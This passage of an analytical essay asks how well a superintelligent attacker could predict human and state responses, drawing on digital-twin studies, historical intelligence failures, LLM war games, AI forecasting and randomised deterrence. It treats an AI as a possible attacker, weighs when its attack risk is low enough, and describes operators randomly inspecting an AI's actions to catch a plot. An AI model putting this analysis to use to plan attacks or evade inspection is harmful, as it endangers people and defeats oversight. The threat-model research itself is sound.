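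Twins given the 500 answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, as the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. If two people rate themselves 2 and 4, and their twins' answers are 3 and 5, the order is right but both answers are wrong. Even the improved correlation is weak, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any version was 0.232.

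The two research groups disagree about whether twins capture individuals. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to the language model's default answers than to those of the people they were meant to imitate. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, twins built from interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time and the default answers 64% of the time. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues mostly predicted people's attitudes from what they had said about their other attitudes and their circumstances, and the interviews directly answered about one in ten of the questions. Peng and colleagues tested predictions about new situations, which an attacker would also need to make.

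### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model on people's choices instead of their descriptions of themselves. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which is about building digital twins from existing survey data, reports that they further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments.

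One of the experiments, the two-step task, tests whether people plan ahead. A participant chooses between two options. Each usually leads to a different second choice, which may bring a reward. Some people work out where each first choice is likely to lead. Others repeat what they did before their last reward, and many do a bit of both.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average error in predicting people's choices in this task is 0.51 on a logarithmic scale. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 60% (e^−0.51 = 0.60) to the option the person chose, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is an improvement, but an attacker would need much more accurate predictions.

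The paper also objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that Centaur models behaviour but not the thinking that produces it. Such a system could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from humans.

An attacker could use a model that predicts choices without explaining them, but would have less reason to trust it in a situation unlike any of the 160 experiments. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build their twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, although they say the cause may be the older Llama model it is built on or the way they presented the questions.

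### Groups and individuals

When Centaur plays the two-step task by itself, it produces roughly the same mix of planners and non-planners as a group of real people. A model can match that mix without being able to identify whether a particular person is a planner.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) shows how accurate predictions about groups can be. Its system uses no interviews or records of individuals. On new questions from surveys it had trained on, its predictions were off by about 4.5 people in 100, meaning that if that many people changed their answers, the prediction would be exactly right. On opinion surveys, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. (Group opinions are also fairly easy to predict. Using the national figure for every group was off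 by only 5.6 people in 100.)

If such a system correctly predicts that 70% of a group supports a policy but has no other information about a particular member, its best guess is that she supports it too. Guesses like that are wrong 30% of the time, and a more precise estimate of the group's opinion wouldn't make them more accurate.

Simulations of groups also have errors. The average answers of Peng and colleagues' twins were about as accurate as a survey of eight to ten real people. The responses of Park and colleagues' revised twins showed which of five experiments had larger effects, but the simulated effects were typically about five times too large.

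*Synthetic Personalities* sets digital twins the modest goal of behaving as a similar person might. That may be enough for a company testing a new product, but two similar presidents might respond to the same attack in opposite ways.

### From survey answers to an attack

Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they chose, for example, whether to cooperate with another player or how much to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins built from both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predictions that everyone would make the average choice were off by 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. So the interviews and surveys, which had helped so much with attitudes, did not improve predictions of these choices. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people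 express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A leader under attack would have far more at stake than these participants did.

The twins also tended to err in one direction, by behaving more rationally than people do. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that protects against a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of the participants refused it, compared with 4% of their twins. If a model of a leader had a similar bias, it might underestimate the chance of retaliation, since retaliating may be irrational once deterrence has failed. The attacker could then strike a leader who would retaliate.

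Twins also seem to rely on precedents. People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected for them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this tendency in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new version the team designed, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. No results have been published on how leaders respond to a nuclear first strike, so training data can't include any. The twins were also worse at telling people apart on political questions and on questions where people want to make a good impression.

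This doesn't prove that a leader's response would be harder to predict than a survey answer. Average scores combine easy questions with hard ones, and some decisions are very easy to predict, such as whether a president would start a nuclear war over a diplomatic insult. The response to a particular attack might be just as predictable, but the attacker would have to know that it was, and scores on other questions can't show that. If the target has a 50% chance of responding and the threshold is 1%, the attacker can mistake only about one responder in a hundred for a non-responder, while the best of these twins got more than a quarter of ordinary survey questions wrong.

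### Choosing the plan that looks safest

An attacker would probably compare many plans and choose the one its model rated highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect worse results than they estimated, even if their estimates are right on average, because the option with the highest estimate is often one they overestimated.

For example, suppose three options are each worth 0, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54. The problem shrinks if some options really are better than others. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler first calculated an average disappointment of 0.22, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007.

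Suppose an attacker considers 1,000 plans, each with a 10% risk of an effective response, and its model wrongly rates 1 in 100 of them as safe. The attacker will choose one of the roughly ten plans rated safe, but that plan still carries a 10% risk. For an attacker who stands to lose 99 times what it could gain, this is as bad a bet as attacking with no model.

If the attacker had assessed only one plan, it would have had a 1% chance of making this mistake. With 1,000 plans and independent errors, the mistake is almost inevitable, because the chance that the model rates none of them as safe is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1,000).

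Searching works better if some plans really are safe. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 carry no risk and the model labels all of them safe. It will also label nine or ten of the others safe, so a plan picked at random from its "safe" list carries an average risk of 1.6%. At least 83 plans would have to carry no risk to bring this average below 1%.

Bastani et al. (2026), in *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain that if the same model chooses a decision and evaluates it, nothing corrects the errors that made the decision look good. A second model could check the first one's choice. If each model approved 1 in 100 of the risky plans, and their errors were independent, both would approve only 1 in 10,000. But two models that learned about a leader from the same speeches would probably make many of the same mistakes. If both wrongly concluded that she was bluffing, they would approve the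 same bad plans.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a judgment of how good the options are likely to be, made before seeing the estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends this too. An attacker that already knew its plans all carried a risk of about 10% would treat a "safe" rating as a probable error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the prior probabilities are supposed to come from, a serious problem when there are no past cases to draw on.

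A superintelligence would know about the optimizer's curse and might have much better priors than any human analyst. If its probabilities were calibrated given everything it knew, including how many plans it had searched, the curse would no longer apply, but the attacker would still have to find out whether those probabilities were calibrated.

### What a noise ceiling does and does not limit

All these scores describe today's models, so they don't limit how well a superintelligence could predict people. There is also some evidence that the predictions could easily be improved. Park and colleagues trained a much smaller model directly on their participants' answers and found that it distorted the overall pattern of answers less than Claude Opus 5.5 did. It also made smaller errors on the economic games (an average of 0.24, against 0.29), but it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone,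 so it was little help in telling one person from another.

Some errors would remain however good the model became. Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences in outcome among people with identical data. Learning error is the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A superintelligence might reduce learning error almost to zero. But if two children have the same 12,942 recorded characteristics and one of them later loses her father, any algorithm that uses only those characteristics must predict the same grade for both.

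The same is true of one person on different days. Suppose a leader would hold back on nine days out of ten and retaliate on the tenth, depending on how she had slept. If the attacker knows only how often she does each, its best single prediction is that she will hold back, which will be right 90% of the time. Greater intelligence can't improve on that without more information. An attacker willing to accept at most a 1% risk of retaliation would have to call off the attack, since a calibrated estimate of the risk is 10%.

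If the attacker could also find out how she had slept, it could wait for a good night and attack the next morning without risk. The 90% ceiling wouldn't apply, because it limited only predictions that ignored her current state. Similarly, someone watching Charles play games in the basement could have predicted his bad term, but nobody could have predicted it from the surveys he and his family completed when he was 9.

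The attacker can use only the parts of her current state that exist before it attacks. It might learn that she is tired, ill or surrounded by cautious advisers. Her reaction to the news of the attack comes too late to use, which is the same problem that limits brain decoding.

Survey retests also can't show how accurately a decision about nuclear war could be predicted at best. People may tick "agree" one week and "strongly agree" the next because they don't much care about the question, but be completely consistent about whether they would ever launch a nuclear weapon. A leader could also have firm opinions on every survey question and be evenly torn about retaliation. Researchers measure consistency by asking people the same question twice, which they couldn't do with the real decision because a leader would face it only once.

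## Predicting leaders in a crisis

National leaders are in some ways easier to predict than survey respondents. They leave behind years of speeches and decisions, and their jobs limit what they can do. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA board that wrote the US government's main intelligence forecasts, listed several reasons why a foreign leader usually behaves as analysts expect. The leader is sane and well informed, has to discuss big decisions with advisers, and knows his country's traditional interests. Kent thought a good analyst could be fairly confident when these conditions hold, and claimed that official forecasts had been right in hundreds of cases.

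But a leader in a crisis may have reasons to hide her intentions and may face a choice unlike any she has made before. Kent was explaining a forecast that had been badly wrong.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships were bringing many weapons to Cuba. On 19 September, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They also considered whether Moscow might install longer-range nuclear missiles, but decided that this would be incompatible with Soviet policy because it would be a much bigger risk than the Soviets had taken before. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

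The analysts had almost no direct evidence either way. Observers in Cuba produced more than a thousand reports in six months, but the CIA's inspector general later found only eight that pointed to such missiles. According to Kent, none of those eight had arrived by 19 September. The analysts therefore relied on the Soviet leadership's caution in earlier crises, and assumed that it knew how strongly Americans felt about Castro. Kent concluded that they had missed the decision because they couldn't believe that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would make such a mistake.

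*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), published in the CIA's own journal, objects that Kent's analysts had imagined a Soviet leader who reasoned like a well-informed Westerner. They were right that Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba, but wrong about what he would do. He calculated that the United States wouldn't dare to act once the missiles were working.

Khrushchev's motives were hard to understand even in hindsight. Two years later, Kent speculated that the Soviets had taken the risk because they thought American resolve was weakening. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that Khrushchev instead saw the United States as aggressive.

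John McCone, the director of the CIA, correctly predicted that the Soviets would take the risk. He told a group of national security officials so on 10 August and kept to this view when Kent and others disagreed. The president therefore had access to both a correct and an incorrect forecast, and more experts supported the incorrect one. An attacker whose models gave conflicting predictions about a leader would have the same difficulty choosing between them.

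Kent had little faith in one popular remedy, having a team play the enemy. He describes an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin and staffed it with real former communists. They soon produced flawless Marxist solutions that, in Kent's opinion, no Soviet leader would have considered. They could think like communists in general but not like Khrushchev, much as digital twins often drift towards a typical answer.

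### Egypt and Syria, 1973

In 1973 Israel had far better evidence than the Americans had in 1962, but its military intelligence service interpreted it using an outdated theory. The theory was that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. It came from reliable sources, and several earlier alarms that ended without a war seemed to confirm it. But in 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had changed his plans. He now wanted a limited war, in which his army would seize a small part of the Sinai Peninsula under cover of air-defence missiles to force negotiations over the rest.

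Egyptian and Syrian forces massed near the front lines, the families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Syria, and a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war was imminent. The leaders of Israeli military intelligence still thought war was unlikely a few hours before the attack on 6 October.

Their chief, Eli Zeira, also chose not to activate a secret means of collecting intelligence that might have settled the question. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) describes research by Uri Bar-Joseph, who thinks nobody will ever fully explain this choice. A psychological study suggested that Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's military superiority. If so, the forecast depended partly on his personality, a source of error that an AI might avoid.

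American analysts understood Sadat better. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) reproduces parts of their estimate from May 1973. They wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences, not in the hope of military gains. That was close to Sadat's actual reasoning. Yet in a document published on the day the war began, analysts wrote that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria. The CIA already had a report of a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions, but Sadat had threatened war many times without starting one, and the troop movements resembled earlier exercises.

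A superintelligence might have weighed this evidence better. Observers could learn little from Egypt massing troops, because it did so both when it was preparing for war and when it wasn't. The departure of the Soviet families was more informative. If an analyst had thought that war was 5% likely, and that such a departure was twenty times as likely before a war as at other times, the departure would have raised the odds of war from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of about 51%. The analyst would then have had good reason to issue a warning, but would still have been almost completely unsure whether Sadat would attack.

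### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

In late 2021 Russia massed troops around Ukraine. The American and British governments concluded that President Vladimir Putin was preparing a full-scale invasion. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion began, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to go ahead.

France and Germany knew about the same troops but were much more doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost, and thought Russia had other options. This resembles the reasoning that failed in 1962 and 1973, when analysts thought that a move would be a mistake and inferred that the leader wouldn't make it. (The invasion did turn out to be enormously costly for Russia, so the French were arguably right about everything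 except Putin's decision.)

According to later press accounts, the Americans did better largely because they had detailed intelligence about Russia's war plans. They didn't have to infer Putin's decision from whether an invasion made sense.

They were much less accurate about how Ukraine would respond. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told Congress in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. Russia made a similar mistake and suffered far more for it. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues, 2022) reports that Russian planners allowed ten days for the invasion.

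Russia's error is especially relevant because Russia, as the attacker, needed to predict the target's response. It had agents throughout Ukraine, and most Ukrainians could speak Russian. Still, the failure may have been due as much to Putin's government as to the difficulty of the problem, since officials who brought him bad news risked their careers. An AI might make a more honest assessment.

The invasion also changed the people whose reactions Russia was trying to predict. In a poll by the Ukrainian firm Rating a few days into the invasion, 91% of respondents supported President Volodymyr Zelensky's actions, about three times as many as in December. Even an accurate prewar survey of Ukrainian opinion could therefore have been misleading.

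An attacker usually can't repeat the American success of 2022, because Putin had already made his plans, whereas the target of an attack normally hasn't decided how to respond. The attacker could try to steal the target's contingency plans, but leaders don't always follow them. At a meeting during the Cuban crisis, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a missile in Cuba shot down an American plane, the United States would bomb the site that fired it. On 27 October a missile shot one down, and Kennedy decided to wait. Anyone who had read the minutes of that meeting would probably have predicted an air strike.

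### Profiling leaders from a distance

Psychologists and political scientists have developed several ways to study leaders they can't interview. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer, working for American intelligence, profiled Adolf Hitler and judged suicide to be his most plausible end. Hitler did kill himself, but one correct prediction doesn't show how reliable such profiles are.

Operational code analysis is a more systematic attempt to measure what a leader believes about politics, such as whether other countries are basically friendly and whether cooperation or force works better. Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young (1998) developed a way to do this by counting verbs. If a leader uses 65 cooperative verbs (such as "help") and 35 hostile ones (such as "threaten") to describe what others do, her score for the friendliness of the political world is 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30. A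 similar calculation with the verbs she uses about her own side shows how cooperative she thinks her strategy should be.

The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis, which uses a leader's word choices to measure seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power, and belief in one's own ability to control events. She prefers unscripted interviews to speeches because speechwriters have less influence on interviews.

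Tests of these methods give them limited support. Hermann (1980) studied 45 heads of government and found links between their personal characteristics and broad tendencies in their countries' foreign policies, such as how readily they acted alone. Stephen Dyson (2006) found that Tony Blair scored high on need for power and belief in control, which fits his decision to join the invasion of Iraq, but Dyson already knew what Blair had decided. An attacker would need evidence from studies in which profilers gave probabilities in advance for a leader's decisions in many crises, and there are few such studies, if any.

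Public statements may also not reveal a leader's private beliefs. Gregory Marfleet (2000) compared Kennedy's public and private statements during the Cuban crisis and found important differences in his operational code. Jonathan Renshon (2009) was more optimistic about using public statements. But Renshon (2008) found that George W. Bush's measured beliefs changed significantly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An accurate profile may therefore stop being accurate when the attack happens.

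A leader may not know how she would react in a crisis. Wright (2025), in *Who will we—and they—be on Day 30 or Day 1000 in deterrence?*, describes an experiment in which most women expected to feel angry and object if a job interviewer asked sexually inappropriate questions. Other women, whom researchers put in that situation, more often felt afraid and answered the questions. Wright also cites evidence that air forces in the Second World War consistently underestimated how well civilians would adapt to bombing. An attacker who could read a leader's beliefs about what she would do might therefore learn only her mistaken forecast.

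Governments don't necessarily rely on the most informative signals. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information and their impressions from personal meetings. Intelligence services paid more attention to military capabilities, which they had the expertise to count.

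Leaders' personal impressions of an adversary have sometimes been accurate. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet intentions had changed, but Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler mistakenly believing that Hitler would keep his word. A superintelligence could weigh such impressions alongside other evidence without favouring whichever kind was most familiar. It would still have to judge, as Reagan and Chamberlain did, whether the person it was observing was sincere.

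### Responses that involve many people

Even a perfect model of one leader may not predict what her country will do. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American plane over Cuba without Khrushchev's permission. Kennedy's advisers initially took the attack as a deliberate escalation by Moscow.

On the same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version of the story, three officers had to agree to fire it, two voted yes, and Vasili Arkhipov saved the world by refusing.

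The main witness, an officer on board called Vadim Orlov, gave a less clear account, in which the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky then either calmed down by himself or let Arkhipov and another officer calm him. Orlov didn't describe a formal vote. In Arkhipov's own account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew low overhead and fired their guns. Savitsky thought they were attacking, but Arkhipov realised they weren't. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order Orlov remembered.

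Arkhipov's presence on B-59 mattered, and it was partly luck, because he was chief of staff of a group of four submarines and could have travelled on another one. To predict what B-59 would do, the Americans would have needed to know who was on board, how those men got along, and what weapons they had.

The other famous case is a false alarm in 1983. In the standard version, as given in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. The article suggests that nuclear war could easily have followed if he had trusted the system.

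That probably exaggerates Petrov's power. He couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from other sources, including radar. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war in this way, though the Russian government had an interest in making its system look safe. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have had very little time to decide, and nobody knows what they would have done.

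Petrov later told the BBC that he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. He believed that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have raised the alarm in his place. If he was right, the message that reached Moscow depended on who was on duty. But his decision is weak evidence of how he would have reacted to a real attack. He was suspicious partly because the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to be much larger.

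If an attacker has to predict 20 people's decisions, is 99% accurate about each person, and makes independent errors, it will be right about all 20 only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). This overstates the difficulty, because most errors don't change the outcome. If only three of the 20 could alter the response, the attacker would be right about all three 97% of the time. Errors may also occur together, since people in the same organisation have similar training and hear the same news. If they always occurred together, the attacker would be right about all 20 people 99% of the time.

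The risk of retaliation also depends on who in the organisation controls it. If retaliation requires a president's order and the attacker correctly predicts she won't give one, its errors about everyone below her make no difference. But if any of 20 officers could retaliate alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one retaliates is about 18%. To bring that below 1%, each officer's chance would have to be under about one in 2,000.

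An attacker might expect the order to retaliate but hope that somebody will disobey it. If 20 people must all cooperate and each is independently 99% likely to, retaliation is still 82% likely. The risk falls below 1% only if each person's chance of obeying is below about 79%. An organisation that trains its members well can be easy to predict, but the attacker would then predict that they will retaliate.

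### War games with language models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models behave like people in simulated crises. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on some actions. The models' choices did not change significantly when they were told that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Those models couldn't predict how one leader's behaviour would differ from another's, though they are now old.

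More recently, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested whether models could predict each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Each action had a score hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

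In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On the same scale, nuclear threats began at 125 points and the use of battlefield nuclear weapons at 450. Payne considers the models generally accurate, but they made some disastrous errors when a game had a deadline.

In one such game, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini expected it to launch a conventional offensive on the next turn, but it chose a large nuclear campaign. A random accident built into the simulation then turned this into all-out nuclear war, an outcome no opponent could have predicted with confidence. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one.

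An attacker that had to judge a predictor by its record on smaller decisions could make the same error. Eighteen turns of restraint seemed like good evidence about GPT-5.2, but they came from a period when it wasn't about to lose. But the sample is small, and the deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed. The models were also predicting other AIs, which may be easier or harder to predict than human leaders.

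RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay, argues that prediction is the wrong goal for conflict simulations. Keay uses a model to simulate hundreds of conflicts, including one over Taiwan in 2030, and studies how they might escalate. In these simulations, leaders tend to be the first to use nuclear weapons when they are about to lose a war, even if their country would survive. His exercises with human players suggested the same. But he gives the model lessons from war games before it starts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the model had reached its conclusion independently.

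Simulations like these could help an attacker notice responses it hadn't considered, even if they don't reliably show how likely each one is.

### AI forecasts of world events

AI has recently become very good at forecasting world events. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

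On 5 September 2026, an AI won a Metaculus seasonal cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on his system and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing power.

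AI forecasting systems can read far more than a human forecaster can. Their developers can also give them only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, then wipe their memory and try again with different instructions. An attacker could use the same method to improve a model of a rival leader, provided the leader had made enough similar decisions to test it on.

The cup is an imperfect comparison with the best human forecasters because its human entrants weren't necessarily among them and its questions covered only about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Four months is long enough for many attackers, however, so the time span matters less than the kind of question.

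An attacker wants to know what the target will do if attacked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI has improved since then but is still behind the best human forecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because a prediction of what happens after an attack can't be scored if nobody attacks.

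Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an attacker. Suppose that past attackers usually struck only when they had learned that their target was weak, so most targets failed to respond. A forecaster might correctly say that targets rarely respond to attacks, but an attacker who struck a strong target because of this statistic would probably get a response. An attacker needs to know what its own attack would cause, not only what has usually followed other attacks.

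Forecasting tournaments reward good probabilities over many questions, so an AI can win one despite being badly wrong about several. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that forecasting companies aim to provide a probability, not a guaranteed result. An attacker who relies on such a forecast may not survive a single bad error.

The scores also give little information about how well forecasters judge very small risks, which matter most to an attacker who will tolerate little risk. Human experts have judged such risks poorly. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that events experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. AI forecasters may be much better, but the usual scoring methods could easily miss a dangerous weakness.

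ForecastBench scores forecasts by their squared error. Suppose the true risk of an effective response is 5% and an AI says 0.5%. Over many such questions, the AI's average score would be only (0.05 − 0.005)² = 0.002 worse than that of a forecaster who says 5%. Answering "50%" to everything gives an average error of 0.25, so a difference of 0.002 would barely affect the rankings. But an attacker with 1 to gain and 99 to lose comes out ahead on average only if the risk is below 1%. If it trusted the AI's answer, it would attack, and at the true risk of 5% it would lose 4 on average.

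## Targets who act to stay unpredictable or bind themselves in advance

A target that knows somebody is modelling it can try to make its response impossible to predict, or commit to a response in advance so firmly that nobody could mistake it. Either approach can work against a superintelligence, though both have drawbacks.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a simple prediction game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player, the guesser, wins a point if the choices match, and the other, the hider, wins it if they differ. A hider who chooses heads 70% of the time will lose 70% of the rounds to a guesser who always chooses heads. But if the hider tosses a fair coin and plays whatever comes up, the guesser wins half the rounds no matter what it does. Even a guesser who could read the hider's mind perfectly would win only half, because nothing in the hider's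 mind affects how the coin will land.

Choosing at random with set probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers two-player games where each side has a finite number of choices and one side's gain is the other's loss. In every such game, each player has a strategy, often a mixed one, that guarantees at least a certain average result, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. In matching pennies, that strategy is to flip a fair coin.

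The guarantee fails if the guesser can observe or predict the coin flip. Schelling warns that the enemy must not be able to observe the method of choosing, the record of the choice, or any preparations that follow from it. Computer-generated random numbers can also be predictable. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), people played rock-paper-scissors against a program that used Python's standard random-number generator, the Mersenne Twister. This generator is fine for an experiment, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive raw outputs can calculate all the later ones. Random numbers generated from radioactive decay cannot be calculated from earlier ones.

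### A response that nobody can know beforehand

Suppose a target announces that if anyone attacks it, a physical random device will pick a number from 1 to 100, and the target will retaliate if the number is 1 or 2. If retaliation always works, an attacker with 1 to gain and 99 to lose can expect

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1.00

from attacking, so it holds back. A perfect model of the target's leaders wouldn't help. When a target responds one time in ten for reasons that already exist, a perfect predictor can find the nine safe occasions and attack on those. Here no occasion is safe or unsafe until the device has picked its number.

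The timing is essential because if the target picked the number in advance and the attacker read it, the attacker could strike in complete safety 98% of the time.

The odds also have to be higher if retaliation might fail, or if the attacker has less to lose. The table gives the chance of ordering retaliation that the device must exceed:

| Attack threshold | Retaliation always works | It works half the time | It works one time in five |
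| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 49% | 49% | 98% | no odds are high enough |

The bottom row describes an AI that expects humans to shut it down eventually and so has little to lose by attacking. A small random risk won't deter it. But its operators can use randomness much more freely than a nuclear state can, because they may respond with only an inspection. Schelling suggests that arms-control inspectors could check a random sample of an adversary's forces. Operators could use a random device to choose which of the AI's actions to examine. If they examine each action with a 10% probability, and a plot requires ten suspicious actions, they have a 65% chance of examining at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the AI can't tell in advance which actions they will examine.

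### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling explains why a target might prefer a small chance of retaliation to a certainty. Let the target's payoff be 1 if its threat prevents the attack, 0 if the attack comes and it does nothing, and −Y if it retaliates and both sides suffer. Let P be the probability that the threat fails for some reason unrelated to its size, such as a misunderstanding or a fanatical opponent. If the target would carry out the threat with probability π, and π is above the attack threshold, then making the threat is worth

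1 − P − P × π × Y

on average. With P = 5% and Y = 500, threatening certain retaliation is worth 0.95 − 25 = −24.05, far worse than making no threat. Threatening a 2% chance is worth 0.95 − 0.50 = +0.45. The smaller threat deters the same opponents and does much less damage when deterrence fails.

This assumes that every opponent who can be deterred has a threshold below 2%. If some have thresholds of 10%, the smaller threat won't stop them. The argument for small odds also weakens if the attack would destroy nearly everything the target values, because the target would then have little left to lose by retaliating.

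Threatening retaliation with only a small probability still leaves a credibility problem, because if the device picks a 1, somebody has to retaliate after retaliating has become pointless. If an attacker could predict that the president would ignore the device, it would have no reason to fear the device.

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" takes the final decision partly out of the threatener's hands. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers, roped together, arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one moves closer to the slippery edge, both are more likely to fall, and the other may give in to stop it. Similarly, a serious crisis increases the danger of war through false alarms, panic or misunderstanding, even if neither government would ever choose war. An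 aggressor has to take that danger into account.

A superintelligence might weaken this version of the threat. Schelling's sources of chance include accidents, the influence of third parties, and imperfections in how governments make decisions. Some of these are unpredictable only because people don't understand them well enough. An attacker with a very good model of the other side's alert procedures might tell which provocations were safe, but it couldn't predict a response that depended on radioactive decay.

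Accidents are the other great weakness. Schelling describes a driver who threatens to crash unless an armed hitchhiker throws his gun out of the window. To make the threat believable, the driver has to speed up, and he may crash before the hitchhiker can comply. With Y = 500, a threat isn't worth making if the chance of carrying it out by accident exceeds 1/(1 + Y), or about 0.2%, even if an attack would be certain without it. A device that stands ready for thirty years would therefore need an accident rate below about one in 15,000 per year.

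An attacker could also disable the device first. If the attacker has a 60% chance of doing this undetected, a 2% risk of retaliation falls to 0.8%, which is low enough for an attacker that accepts only risks below 1%. Five separate devices, each with a 2% chance of ordering retaliation, would still deter that attacker if only one survived. If all five survived, the total chance of retaliation would be 9.6%, which may be more than the target wants.

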